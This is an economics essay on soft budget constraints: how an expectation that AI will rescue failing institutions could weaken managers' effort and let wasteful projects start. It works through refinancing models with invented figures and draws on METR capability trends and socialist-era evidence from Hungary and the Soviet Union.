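# Soft budget constraints when AI is expected to rescue failing institutions

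## What a soft budget constraint is, and how an AI could be the rescuer

An organisation has a soft budget constraint if it can expect others to cover its losses when it fails. The Hungarian economist János Kornai (1928–2021) coined the term after studying Hungary's state-owned firms in the 1970s. Many lost money year after year, but the state never let them close. A ministry would grant a subsidy, the tax office would waive a bill, or a state bank would lend again. Managers came to count on this. A firm's survival depended far more on good relations with the ministry than on cutting costs, so managers spent more of their time on those relations.

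A household cannot for long spend more than it earns, owns and can borrow. Economists call that limit its budget constraint, and they had usually assumed that firms face the same limit. Kornai saw that a firm faces it only if somebody enforces it when the money runs out. An organisation has a hard budget constraint when it must shrink or close if its losses persist. There are degrees between hard and soft, because managers seldom know what will happen. They have only an expected rescue, which is their belief, before any failure, about how likely a rescue is.

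In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) dated the first statement of his idea to 1976 and disagreed with economists who apply it only to loss-making socialist firms. He found the same pattern in capitalist economies and in many kinds of organisation. The supported organisation may be a firm, a bank, a council, a hospital or a state. The rescuer, called the "supporting organisation" in the literature, covers the losses or does the work the organisation is failing to do. A rescue (or bailout) is any act that averts the failure: money, credit, forbearance towards a debtor who cannot pay, or work done on the organisation's behalf.

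Until recently, work on that scale required people, who were expensive and scarce. AI systems can now do some of it. The question is whether an institution that expects AI to repair its failures will behave as Kornai's firms did when they expected a subsidy.

### Refusing before, paying after

The problem is one of timing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that closing a loss-making firm would cost a government 15 million in unemployment pay and lost services, and that saving it would cost 10 million. Once the firm has failed, saving it is cheaper by 5 million. But a few years earlier, the chance of failure is 10% if the managers believe the government will let the firm close, and 40% if they expect a rescue, because they then take less care. The government's expected bill is therefore 1.5 million if the managers believe it will refuse (10% of 15 million) and 4 million if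 they expect a rescue (40% of 10 million).

So the government wants to refuse a rescue beforehand but pay for one afterwards. The managers can work this out, so they discount whatever the government announces in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Stern warnings do not solve it, but a commitment device might. This is an arrangement that makes the promise not to rescue believable because the government would either suffer for breaking it or be unable to break it.

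Like a rescue, insurance pays out after a loss and can produce moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. But the insurer and the customer agree on the terms in advance. The insurer charges a premium that rises with the risk, leaves part of the loss with the customer, and can inspect the premises. A rescuer in Kornai's sense has collected no premium and set no terms, and has often said publicly that it would not pay.

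An unexpected rescue cannot have changed what the managers did earlier, but it may well change what they and other managers who read about it do next. Under Kornai's test, a single bailout does not create a soft budget constraint, which develops only once people expect another bailout. A list of rescues is therefore incomplete evidence for researchers, because it records what rescuers did, while the theory concerns what supported organisations believed beforehand.

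### Why rescuers pay

Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland distinguished six motives for rescue in 2003. The most businesslike is a sunk stake, meaning money already in a project that stopping would not bring back. A bank that has lent 50 million for a half-built factory may recover more by lending another 10 million than by walking away. If so, it will lend, even if it regrets the original loan. The refinancing model, the standard mathematical treatment of soft budgets, starts from this motive. A ministry or parent company may act from paternalism, because it feels responsible for the organisations under it. Politicians rescue to keep votes and to avoid unrest when a closure would put many people out of work. Officials and loan officers rescue to protect their reputations, since a closure would expose a decision they approved. Other rescuers fear spillovers, because a large bank's failure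 can bring down its creditors. The phrase "too big to fail" refers to this fear. Corrupt rescuers pay because they get something in return.

Economists still disagree about which motive for rescuing firms mattered most in the socialist economies. Kornai stressed paternalism, which he saw as solidarity between the higher bodies and the firms below them. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40*, an article from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, credits him with coining the concept but argues that there were stronger reasons than solidarity.

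The dispute matters for AI because cheaper rescue should change some rescuers' decisions more than others, depending on their motives. A ministry that feels responsible for its hospitals, and has refused to help them only because it could not afford to, will presumably stop refusing when help becomes cheap. A bank that has already put money into bad projects will find more of them worth finishing. But a government that fears a banking collapse would have paid almost any price to prevent it, so a lower price changes its decision very little. These are inferences from the theory, and no one has measured these effects for AI.

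A year before Kornai's first statement, the American economist James Buchanan described a similar trap in charity. *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, his 1975 essay, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025, separates an active form of the dilemma from a passive one. In the active form, the Samaritan would rather help than not, whatever the recipient does, but would most like to help someone who also works. The recipient sees that help will come either way and stops working. In the passive form, the Samaritan would rather give nothing to a person who works but cannot bear to give nothing to a person who does not, so the recipient gets help by not working. Economists mostly cite the dilemma for the harm that help can do to recipients. Alain Marciano's 2021 column in ProMarket points out that Buchanan was at least as interested in the helper, who needs what he called strategic courage, the willingness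 to watch someone suffer now so that fewer people rely on rescue later. This is harder the more the Samaritan cares about the recipient, and Kornai's ministries had the same trouble with their firms.

### How to recognise a soft constraint

Researchers can't observe an expectation of rescue directly, so they rely on indirect evidence. Kornai, Maskin and Roland's indicators are subsidies, tax arrears that the authorities leave uncollected, bad loans that banks keep renewing, the survival of firms that have lost money for years, and managers' survey answers about whether they expect help.

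Any of these can mislead on its own. A subsidy may be the agreed price of a service, such as a bus line to a remote village that no operator would run otherwise. Tax arrears may only show that the tax office is slow. A recession leaves banks with bad loans even where they lent carefully and will not lend to those borrowers again. Many young technology firms survive years of losses because investors chose to fund their growth, and those investors can stop. Managers answering a survey may be boasting of their independence or lobbying.

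Rescuers also switch channels. A government under pressure to cut subsidies can let tax arrears grow instead, and a researcher who counted only subsidies would wrongly report that the budget constraint had hardened. Studying what happened to Hungarian firms after 1990 therefore requires tracking several channels at once. A researcher who counts only actual rescues can also miss a soft budget constraint. A bank whose creditors are sure of a state rescue can borrow cheaply for decades without needing one, so the record would show no rescue even though the expectation of one had affected every loan.

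AI may make soft budget constraints harder to measure. When a rescue consists of work, such as a supplier's AI repairing a hospital's neglected software for free, no subsidy, arrears or bad loan appears in anyone's accounts. Researchers would then have to rely almost entirely on surveys of whether institutions expect to be rescued, which are the easiest indicator to get wrong.

### Three meanings of an AI backstop

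An AI backstop is AI that people expect to repair, replace or pay for what an institution fails to do. The phrase covers three situations that have little in common except that they all involve AI.

In one, AI does the work the institution is failing to do. For example, a benefits office falls a year behind with its claims, and AI agents clear the backlog. Whether this fits the definition of a soft budget constraint depends on who supplies the agents and who bears the cost. An office that buys them at full price from its own budget has not been rescued. If a ministry or an AI company provides them for little or nothing because the office would otherwise collapse, this is a rescue in Kornai's sense, and the rescuer is the ministry or the company, which could have refused. The six motives belong to that body, and the AI only gives it the ability to act on them.

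A harder case is an AI system with standing authority to fix whatever breaks. Someone decided once to grant that authority, but no person decides on each rescue. The arrangement resembles insurance without a premium, and the institutions it covers can treat rescue as close to certain.

In another situation, AI makes rescue cheaper for a human rescuer. A government still decides whether to step in, but it can now audit the accounts, rebuild the computer systems or run the service for a fraction of the former cost. This fits the definition, and it can turn a hard constraint soft without changing anyone's motives. If saving the invented firm had once cost 20 million and closing it 15 million, the government would have let it close. The managers would have known this without any promise from the government, and the expected bill would have been 1.5 million. If AI then cuts the cost of rescue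 to 10 million, the government will pay after a failure, and the managers know that too. The expected bill rises to 4 million, so the government is worse off even though rescue is cheaper.

That result does not hold if rescue becomes cheap enough. If AI cut the cost to 2 million and the chance of failure stayed at 40%, the expected bill would be 0.8 million, which is less than under the hard constraint. The break-even cost in this example is 3.75 million. Rescue therefore does harm only when it costs more than that but little enough that the rescuer would still choose it after a failure. That range widens if managers grow more careless as rescue becomes more certain.

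In the remaining situation, an institution treats future gains from AI as money it already has. For example, a council writes savings from automation into next year's budget before it has made them, or a treasury counts on AI to raise growth and so reduce its debt relative to the economy. The institution is relying on a forecast that may be wrong. This does not meet the strict definition of a soft budget constraint, because nobody decides whether to rescue the institution, and so it has no one to lobby.

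A council that counts on AI savings may put off painful cuts just as a council that counts on a grant does, but the remedy is different. A better forecast corrects over-optimism, while a commitment device would not help because there is no rescuer to bind. Over-optimism and a soft budget constraint can also occur together. A council that half-believes its AI savings, and also believes that central government will fill the gap if they fail to appear, has a soft budget constraint, with central government as the rescuer. Asking who would pay if the savings fell short helps to tell whether a council is being over-optimistic or expecting a rescue.

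### How much work AI can take over

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of how large a job AI can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

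METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long human experts need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

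METR's tasks also differ from the work of rescuing a failing institution. They are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR compares the models with skilled people who lack the context of someone already in the job. It found that AI agents do worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two in the title, on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. An insolvent hospital, with undocumented systems and quarrels between departments, would be messier than METR's tasks or Epoch's.

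A soft budget constraint depends on what people expect AI to do when an institution fails, which may be years away. A manager deciding in late 2026 whether to replace an ageing records system has to guess what help will be available in late 2028. At METR's pace, two years would bring between six and seven doublings, roughly a hundredfold increase. The pace may not last, but a manager who believes it will has a reason to wait, and that belief is enough to change the decision.

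### No direct test so far

No known study measures how an organisation's effort, innovation or risk-taking changes when it expects AI to rescue it. The closest work looks at related problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI companies themselves expect a government rescue, which it calls charity hazard. It says this requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response, and an industry important enough to the economy or national security that the government will prop it up. The paper treats the first condition as met until someone can rule out the catastrophes experts warn of, and the second as more likely to be met over time. It adds that the more people expect a disaster to bring a regulatory backlash, the less they should expect a bailout.

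*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) considers the problem from the rescuer's side. Banks that know the state insures part of their risk can behave in ways that make a bailout more likely. The paper argues that when banks and their regulators both delegate work to AI, each side has a new agent to supervise, one with more ways to act unseen than a human employee has. This is a theoretical argument about control, and the paper does not measure what banks do when they expect an AI-assisted rescue.

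A direct test would compare similar organisations that expect different amounts of AI help, recording how they behave before any of them fails. Economists have done something close to this with human rescuers, using court rulings or changes in the law that altered expectations on a known date. Those studies measured how organisations behave when they expect governments or banks to rescue them, so applying the results to AI requires a further inference.

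## How cheaper rescue changes which projects start and how hard managers work

Until someone runs such a test, predictions about an AI backstop have to start from models of human rescuers. The refinancing model comes from *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995). In it, a funder's earlier investment in a project is enough on its own to lead the funder to rescue it. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) reduces the model to a few lines of algebra.

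### Why a bank pays twice

An entrepreneur with no money of her own asks a bank to fund a project. A fast project needs one unit of capital, finishes in one period and makes money. A slow project needs a second unit and a second period, and loses money. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has lent the first unit.

The bank takes all the measurable return. The entrepreneur gets only a private return, such as a better reputation, perks, or whatever she can divert to herself. This private return is positive if the project finishes and negative if the bank abandons it halfway, so she will start a slow project only if she expects the bank to fund it to completion.

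Suppose the bank has lent one unit and learns that the project is slow. If it stops, it loses 1. If it lends a second unit, it gets back the recoverable value V, which is what the finished project is expected to bring in, less the cost of supervising it. Its overall result is then V − 2, which is better than losing 1 whenever V is greater than 1. But the project was worth starting only if V was greater than 2. If V is between 1 and 2, the bank will finish a project it would not have started had it known the project was slow. The entrepreneur can work this out too, so she applies for the loan.

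The bank refinances only to limit its loss on a bad loan, so a soft budget constraint can arise without politics, a sense of duty to the entrepreneur or fear of unrest. Other motives make rescue more likely. When Maskin and Xu replace the bank with a government that also values jobs, the government refinances even more readily because it gains more from a finished project.

To stop the bank from funding a rescue, Dewatripont and Maskin split the money between two banks with one unit each. The first bank then has nothing left for a second loan, so the entrepreneur has to ask the other bank. That alone would not prevent a rescue, since the second bank could lend in return for a share of the proceeds. The obstacle is that the second bank cannot observe the first bank's supervision.

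An example with invented numbers shows how the deal fails. Suppose a finished slow project pays 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that raising its probability of success to p costs 2p² in supervision. A single bank does best at p = 75%, where expected revenue is 2.25 and supervision costs 1.125, leaving V = 1.125. This exceeds the second loan of 1, so the bank refinances and loses 0.875 overall instead of 1.

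With two banks, the second bank needs to get back, on average, the 1 it lends. If it believes the chance of success is 75%, it will ask for 1.33 when the project succeeds. That leaves the first bank only 1.67 out of 3, so the first bank would supervise only enough to give a 42% chance of success. The second bank foresees this and asks for 2.4. The first bank would then keep 0.6 and supervise only enough for a 15% chance. At 15%, the second bank would need 6.67, which is more than the project can ever pay, so it doesn't lend. Entrepreneurs with slow projects expect this and don't apply, so the banks fund only fast projects.

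The threat of abandoning a project deters only people who would be hurt if it were abandoned. An entrepreneur who profits even from a half-finished project, perhaps because she has drawn a salary from it, will start one whether there is one bank or two.

Dewatripont and Maskin call softness the "normal" state of affairs in their framework, and they think what needs explaining is how a budget constraint ever becomes hard. Other economists have used the same reasoning to explain weak innovation under central planning.

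Hard budget constraints can also discourage good long-term projects. In a richer version of the model, capable entrepreneurs can choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a long one with a high profit. If all the banks are small, nobody will fund the second period, so capable entrepreneurs choose the quick project. Banks then do better to stay small, because a large bank would attract the bad long projects and none of the good ones. If all the banks are large, capable entrepreneurs choose the long project, and their profits more than cover the losses on the bad ones. Either situation can persist, but the one with large banks is better overall. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies seemed to plan further ahead than American and British ones, though they called the model highly stylised and did not test it.

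### What happens when the second loan gets cheaper

AI would affect this model mainly by changing the cost, c, of finishing a project that has gone wrong. The initial stake is still 1. Once that stake is spent, the financier will rescue the project if V is greater than c, but the project was worth starting only if V was greater than 1 + c. A project with V between c and 1 + c is wasteful because the financier will finish it even though it loses money overall.

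The table uses made-up figures to show two hypothetical projects, with recoverable values of 0.8 and 1.3, as the cost of rescue falls.

| Cost of rescue (c) | Values of V at which projects are wasteful | Overall result if V = 0.8 | Overall result if V = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 (no rescue, so it never starts) | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
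| 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Cheaper rescue moves the wasteful range down without widening it. The project with V = 1.3 does better with each cut in the rescue cost, and becomes worth starting once that cost falls below 0.3. When rescue cost 1, nobody started the project with V = 0.8, because everybody knew the financier would not rescue it. When rescue costs 0.5, the project goes ahead and loses 0.7. Further cuts reduce that loss but never remove it, because even a free rescue does not recover the first unit spent. The same holds for every project with V below 1.

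When a government is already responsible for a loss-making firm, closing it would also cost money, so a cheap enough rescue can leave the government better off than a hard budget constraint would. But the refinancing model is about projects that do not exist yet, and cheap rescue can lead people to start projects that should not be started.

Whether cheaper rescue leaves the financier better off depends on which projects entrepreneurs could propose. Suppose they have 100 slow projects with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 40 with values spread evenly between 1 and 2. The financier can't tell any of them from fast projects, whose profits keep it in business. When rescue costs 1, only the 40 start, and the financier loses 20 in total. When rescue is free, all 140 start. The financier gains 20 on the 40 but loses 50 on the 100, so its total loss rises to 30. If there were instead 40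 projects in the lower range and 100 in the upper, the financier would lose 50 when rescue costs 1 and gain 30 when it is free. So cheap rescue should do the most good in fields with many nearly viable projects and the most harm where bad ideas are plentiful.

AI may also make projects cheaper to start, which would be an improvement. The wasteful range is as wide as the sunk stake, so halving the stake halves the range.

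Cheaper rescue can also let a bad project go ahead when two banks are involved. The banks' deal previously collapsed because the second bank had to recover a whole unit. If AI cuts the cost of finishing the project to 0.5, the deal holds. The second bank lends 0.5 and asks for 1 on success. The first bank keeps 2, which makes it worth supervising enough to raise the chance of success to 50%, and at 50% the second bank breaks even. (A deal with less supervision is also possible in the equations, but Dewatripont and Maskin assume that banks settle on the best one available.) The project is still bad because it has cost 1.5 and has a recoverable value of only 1.

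The first bank may not need a partner. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a bank's "size" in their model means its liquidity, or how much it can still lend. They describe the centre of a planned economy as too liquid, since it can print money to refinance projects. A bank with half a unit left to lend could not afford a rescue at the old price, but it can at the new one. If this carries over to AI, splitting up the sources of finance will stop working as a way to commit lenders to refusing rescues when rescue becomes cheap. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has observed it.

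### Effort, and what the manager keeps

So far, each project's type has been fixed from the start. Dewatripont and Maskin also sketch a variant in which the entrepreneur's effort determines how long the project takes. A single bank could pay her a bonus for finishing early, but the bonus might be so large that the loan would no longer be worth making. With two banks, she works hard without a bonus because she fears the project will be terminated.

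A simple formula, again an illustration, shows how expected rescue weakens that fear. Let e be the manager's effort, measured as the probability that the organisation stays out of trouble. Survival is worth B to the manager. If the organisation fails, a rescue comes with probability q, and the manager then keeps a share s of B. Effort costs ke²/2, where k measures how burdensome it is, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. The manager's expected payoff is

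eB + (1 − e)qsB − ke²/2.

A little more effort makes it more likely that the manager gets B and less likely that the manager has to fall back on a rescue worth qsB on average. The benefit of extra effort is therefore B(1 − qs), and its cost is ke. The manager stops where they are equal:

e = B(1 − qs)/k.

If B = 0.8 and k = 1, a manager with no prospect of rescue (q = 0) exerts effort of 0.8, and the organisation fails 20% of the time. If the manager expects a 90% chance of rescue (q = 0.9) and would keep everything afterwards (s = 1), effort drops to 0.08 and the organisation fails 92% of the time. If rescue is just as likely but the manager would keep only a quarter (s = 0.25), effort is 0.62 and the organisation fails 38% of the time.

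The difference between 92% and 38% comes entirely from the terms of the rescue. In the formula, q and s matter only through their product, so even a rescue that is certain to save the institution does not reduce the manager's effort if the manager gets nothing out of it.

Cheaper rescue will tend to raise q, but it could raise or lower s. A bailout with public money is visible and embarrassing, and someone often loses a job over it. If AI agents clear a backlog over a weekend, outsiders may not notice, and the manager may keep nearly everything. But rescuers often keep failed managers on because they need them. Dewatripont and Maskin note that a lender could threaten poor entrepreneurs with legal sanctions, but that the threat is not very credible if the lender needs those same people to complete the project. If an AI could do the manager's job, the rescuer could save the organisation and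 dismiss the manager.

AI should also make it easier for managers to be careful, for instance by checking accounts or testing software, and this lowers k. But a lower k does not make up for the effort lost when rescue is painless and nearly certain. In the case where effort was 0.08, halving k raises effort only to 0.16.

The formula assumes that managers take care only to keep their jobs. A hospital director who would be ashamed to harm patients will not let effort fall to 0.08, whatever the ministry does afterwards. The numbers are useful for comparing rescue terms, but they are not forecasts of how real managers behave.

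### When the rescuer can see why an organisation failed

A rescuer that could tell bad luck from neglect could help only the unlucky. Suppose bad luck strikes a quarter of organisations however careful they are. With no rescue, this risk lowers the manager's effort from 0.8 to 0.6, since effort would be wasted a quarter of the time. If the rescuer reliably saves only the careful organisations that were unlucky, effort returns to 0.8. Selective rescue therefore beats both refusing everybody and helping everybody, since effort is only 0.06 when every failed organisation has a 90% chance of a painless rescue. Cheap AI audits would seem to make such selection practical.

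Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, gives a reason for doubt. He studies a principal, who sets a task and can punish failure, and an agent, who carries it out. He shows that when it becomes easier for the principal to learn about the agent's performance, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats, because a refusal to renegotiate is less believable. The agent's incentives may then weaken.

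Suppose a ministry threatens to close any clinic that overspends. Half of the clinics that overspend are good ones, each worth 10 to the ministry if it stays open, and the other half are worth 2 each. A replacement clinic would be worth 7. If the ministry cannot tell them apart, an overspending clinic is worth 6 on average, less than a replacement, so the ministry closes them all and its threat is believable. If an AI audit then shows which clinics are good, the ministry keeps those open because they are worth more than their replacements. Their managers know this in advance, so they can overspend without fear of closure.

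The audit that helped the unlucky showed how careful managers had been, while the clinic audit showed what the clinics would be worth in future. A real audit would show both, but once an organisation has failed, only its future value affects what the rescuer stands to gain. In the refinancing model, the condition for rescue is that V exceeds c, regardless of whose fault the failure was. A ministry that has promised to save the unlucky and abandon the negligent will therefore be tempted to save a negligent hospital too, if the hospital is worth saving. So selective rescue needs its own commitment device.

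The two-bank example supports the same conclusion. The arrangement discouraged slow projects only because the second bank could not see how well the first had supervised. If AI let the second bank check this, it could set its terms accordingly. The first bank would then get the full benefit of its supervision and would supervise up to 75% again, so the second loan would be made even at the old cost of 1.

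Information can also help. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the problem arises only because the bank cannot recognise a slow project before it lends. An AI that could do this would solve the problem, because the bank would refuse the loan while it still had nothing at stake. Knowing about neglect can also be useful afterwards, if the rescuer uses it to decide what happens to the manager rather than the organisation. A ministry can dismiss a negligent director without closing a valuable hospital, so it can more easily carry out a threat of dismissal than a threat of closure.

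*Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) later found that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows. Managers might therefore reveal less to a rescuer with excellent audits, though whether AI audits would have that effect is an open question.

### Could a possible bailout make a lender tougher?

A higher chance of rescue has so far meant weaker discipline. Anjos, Demirci and Oliveira (2026) argue in *Third-party bailouts and tough lenders* that it can sometimes strengthen discipline if the rescuer is someone other than the lender.

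In the model, a lender deals with a long series of borrowers, each of whom can work or shirk. When a project fails, the lender can be soft and keep it going, or be tough and move to close it. Closing it means giving up whatever the project could still have earned. But later borrowers can see what the lender did, and if it is ever soft, they all expect it to be soft again and shirk. The lender is therefore willing to be tough only if its reputation is worth more than the money it gives up.

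Now a third party, such as a government, may step in when the lender is tough. If it does, the project survives, and the lender keeps its reputation and recovers most of its money. The more likely such a bailout is, the less the lender expects to lose by being tough. But it also gives the borrower less reason to fear failure, and Anjos and colleagues accept that this ordinary moral hazard dominates if bailouts become too likely.

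In the paper's numerical example, a borrower who works succeeds half the time and one who shirks always fails. The lender gets 0.6 from a success and 0.3 from a failed project that it keeps going, and it discounts the future by 15% per borrower. With these numbers, the paper's conditions hold only if the probability of a bailout is between about 24% and 84%. Below that range the lender gives in, and above it the borrower shirks even though the lender is tough.

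Borrower and lender are jointly better off over a narrower range, when the bailout probability is between about 67% and 84%. Without bailouts, the lender is soft, the borrower shirks, and their joint payoff is 1.23 per project. When the bailout probability reaches 24%, the lender can be tough, and the joint payoff falls to about 1.08 because many failed projects now close. It rises above 1.23 only at a probability of about 67%. These totals do not include the cost to the rescuer or the effects on anyone else. Anjos and colleagues say a fuller analysis would have to include such effects.

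The example also favours their argument. With no prospect of a bailout, the lender makes 0.3 per project whether it is tough or soft, so it has no reason to bear any cost for its reputation. A small change would give it a reason. If a failed project kept 65% of its later value instead of 70%, the lender would get 0.25 from being soft and would be willing to be tough even with no prospect of a bailout. Bailouts would then not increase effort when their probability is low, and would still eliminate it when their probability is above 84%.

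Anjos and colleagues' appendix ties the probability of a bailout to its cost, so it can be used to explore the effect of AI. The rescuer's cost varies at random between zero and some maximum, and the rescuer steps in when the cost is less than its gain from the rescue. As long as the maximum stays above that gain, halving the maximum doubles the probability of rescue. Suppose the probability starts at 10%. If AI cuts the maximum cost by 60%, the probability rises to 25%, which is just high enough for the lender to be tough. If AI cuts it by 90%, rescue is certain and the borrower shirks. So a fall in the cost of rescue could improve discipline for a while, but a larger fall would undo the improvement.

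The argument also assumes that the lender and the rescuer are separate. It would apply if an AI company repaired a hospital's systems for free after the ministry had refused to pay, but not if the ministry that sets the hospital's budget sent in its own AI agents, because that ministry cannot refuse to pay and leave the rescue to somebody else. The model's loan terms stay the same however likely a bailout is, whereas real lenders would probably change them.

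Anjos and colleagues assume that the borrower stays on after a bailout, for instance because the firm needs the borrower's knowledge, and does at least as well as under a soft lender. But if a bailout left the borrower with less than 85% of what a soft lender would have allowed, working would remain the better choice in their example even if the bailout were certain. A rescuer might be able to impose such terms if its AI could take over the borrower's job, but would find it harder if it still needed the borrower to explain undocumented systems.

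## State enterprises in Hungary and the Soviet Union

The models predict that managers who are sure of a rescue will take less care and start worse projects. State firms under socialism come close to a test of this, because for decades almost none closed. In Hungary, about 26 enterprises a year ceased activity between 1976 and 1982, many for non-financial reasons. Kornai gives this figure in his 1995 lecture *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System*.

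### Effort when closure is not a threat

The managers' behaviour is easiest to see in 1990 and 1991, when Hungarian firms were losing their export markets in the Soviet bloc but did not yet face an effective bankruptcy law. Szanyi (2002), in *Bankruptcy Regulations, Policy Credibility and Asset Transfers in Hungary*, describes how many state firms waited for the government to step in. They kept making goods that ended up in storage, and their debts mounted. Some managers thought waiting was ethically right, since they had not caused the crisis.

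Szanyi summarises a survey of 100 state enterprises undergoing formal restructuring. Their sales per worker fell by 10% between 1990 and 1992. In the group that lost the most business, sales dropped to 13% of their earlier level in two years while employment dropped only to 29%, so sales per worker fell by more than half. The sample was not random. Some of this slack also reflects the speed of the collapse, because a firm that loses most of its customers in two years will have too many workers for a while even if nobody is going to rescue it.

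Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, studied loss-making state enterprises during China's reforms and found that non-production staff, investments with below-average returns, and excessive bonuses contributed significantly to the losses. Each factor fits a different account of why rescues happen. Surplus staff suggest a government that wants jobs, poor investments suggest a funder that cannot abandon projects it has already put money into, and large bonuses suggest managers and workers who take what they can while somebody else covers the loss.

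A firm may have surplus staff because the state obliges it to keep workers it does not need, rather than because of low effort. The state then has to cover the cost, so part of what looks like a rescue is payment for keeping those workers employed, and selling the firm to private owners would not end the subsidies. Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, calls this the policy burden hypothesis and tests it against the view that state ownership itself causes soft budget constraints.

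Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell's 2002 review of 31 studies found that firms in the former socialist countries generally restructured more where budget constraints were harder. That agrees with the theory, but the causation could partly run the other way. Governments give most of their help to firms that are already failing, so subsidized firms would perform worse even if the subsidies had no effect on managers.

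### Research projects that nobody stops

Expected rescue also affects which new ideas a funder pays for. Qian and Xu argue in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* that nobody can tell at the outset which innovations will turn out badly, and that by the time this becomes clear, a central funder has sunk too much money to stop. Maskin and Xu set out the 1998 version of the model, which extends the refinancing model to research.

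- At date 0, the funder decides whether to screen proposals. Experts and committees estimate what each project will cost, which takes both time and money.
- At date 1, the funder pays for research. While doing it, the innovator learns whether the project will be cheap or expensive to finish, but the funder does not.
- At date 2, both kinds of project need money for development. An innovator with an expensive project could stop here.
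- At date 3, a cheap project is finished and earns money if it works. An expensive one has earned nothing and needs a further investment.
- At date 4, the expensive project is finished, if the funder has paid again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that research costs 1, development costs 3 and further investment costs 4, and that a finished project earns 5 on average. A cheap project needs only research and development, so it makes a profit of 1. An expensive project also needs the further investment, so it costs 8 and loses 3. But by date 3 the funder has already spent 4, and spending another 4 will bring in 5, so the funder does better by finishing the project than by abandoning it. The innovator gains personally from a finished project and can foresee this rescue, so he doesn't reveal at date 2 that the project is expensive. If he knew that no rescue would come, he would stop at date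 2, and the project would lose only the 1 spent on research.

A funder that cannot refuse the last payment has to keep expensive projects out at the start, and how well it does so depends on the quality of its screening. The table shows the funder's total result, before the cost of screening, for 100 proposals, of which 60 are cheap and 40 are expensive. The funder backs only the proposals classified as cheap. Accuracy is the share of all proposals classified correctly.

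| Screening | Funder that always pays again | Funder that can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −60 | +20 |
| 60% accurate | −12 | +20 |
| 95% accurate | +51 | +55 |

With accurate screening, the two funders do almost equally well. With poor screening, the funder that always pays again would do better to fund nothing, because the 16 expensive projects that pass cost more than the 36 cheap ones earn. Poor screening also turns away 24 good projects. The funder that can refuse earns 20 with or without screening, so it can skip the screening committees and start sooner.

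The model therefore predicts that central funding will work where the science is already known and fail where it is new. Maskin and Xu say that experience bears this out. The standard examples are aerospace and computers. The Soviet Union did comparatively well in aerospace, where engineers understood the relevant physics from the outset. When its computer industry began, the science was new, and officials had little basis for judging proposals.

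Two industries are weak evidence, though, and they may have differed in other ways. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on Soviet technology policy, describes a traditional strategy of concentrating scarce resources on a few high-priority projects. An industry that got money and engineers first might succeed even if officials screened its proposals badly.

Chulkov (2014), in *Innovation in centralized organizations*, prefers an explanation that does not depend on rescue. The paper compares hierarchies, in which a proposal must pass every level, with polyarchies, in which any one of several independent reviewers can approve it. If each reviewer passes 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, two reviewers in a hierarchy will approve 49% of the good and 9% of the bad, while two in a polyarchy will approve 91% and 51%. The hierarchy would reject about half the good proposals even if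 it could stop any project at any time. Both explanations predict timid central funders. They differ on projects that go wrong after approval, which Qian and Xu expect to continue.

The Soviet authorities did stop some projects. From 1932 to 1939, Soviet engineers tried and failed to build a steam turbine to power aircraft. Harrison, in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, found that sunk costs often loosened the budgets of individual projects, but that the authorities tightened them periodically. They ended the steam programme despite what they had already spent. This suggests that they were slow to stop funding it, but not unable to.

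### Several funders who know different things

Market economies also have large funders with plenty of money, so something other than a lack of money must help them stop funding failing projects. *Soft Budget Constraint and the Optimal Choices of Research and Development Projects Financing* (Huang and Xu, 1998) suggests that having several funders can help, provided each has private information.

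In Huang and Xu's model, two firms have paid for a project that now needs more money and can be finished under plan A or plan B. Each firm holds private evidence about which plan is better. The firms have arranged their shares so that the more strongly the first firm's evidence favours plan A, the more that firm would gain from plan B. The reverse holds for the second firm. Neither will report its evidence honestly, and Huang and Xu show that no scheme of payments between the firms can both make them report honestly and pick the right plan. The firms could choose a plan by tossing a coin, but closing the project may be better.

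Suppose the right plan would earn 5, the wrong one would earn 1, and finishing the project costs 4. A single funder that holds all the evidence picks the right plan and pays to finish. Two firms that choose between the plans by tossing a coin can expect to earn only 3, so they close the project. Because the innovator can foresee this, they do not hide a bad project from the firms.

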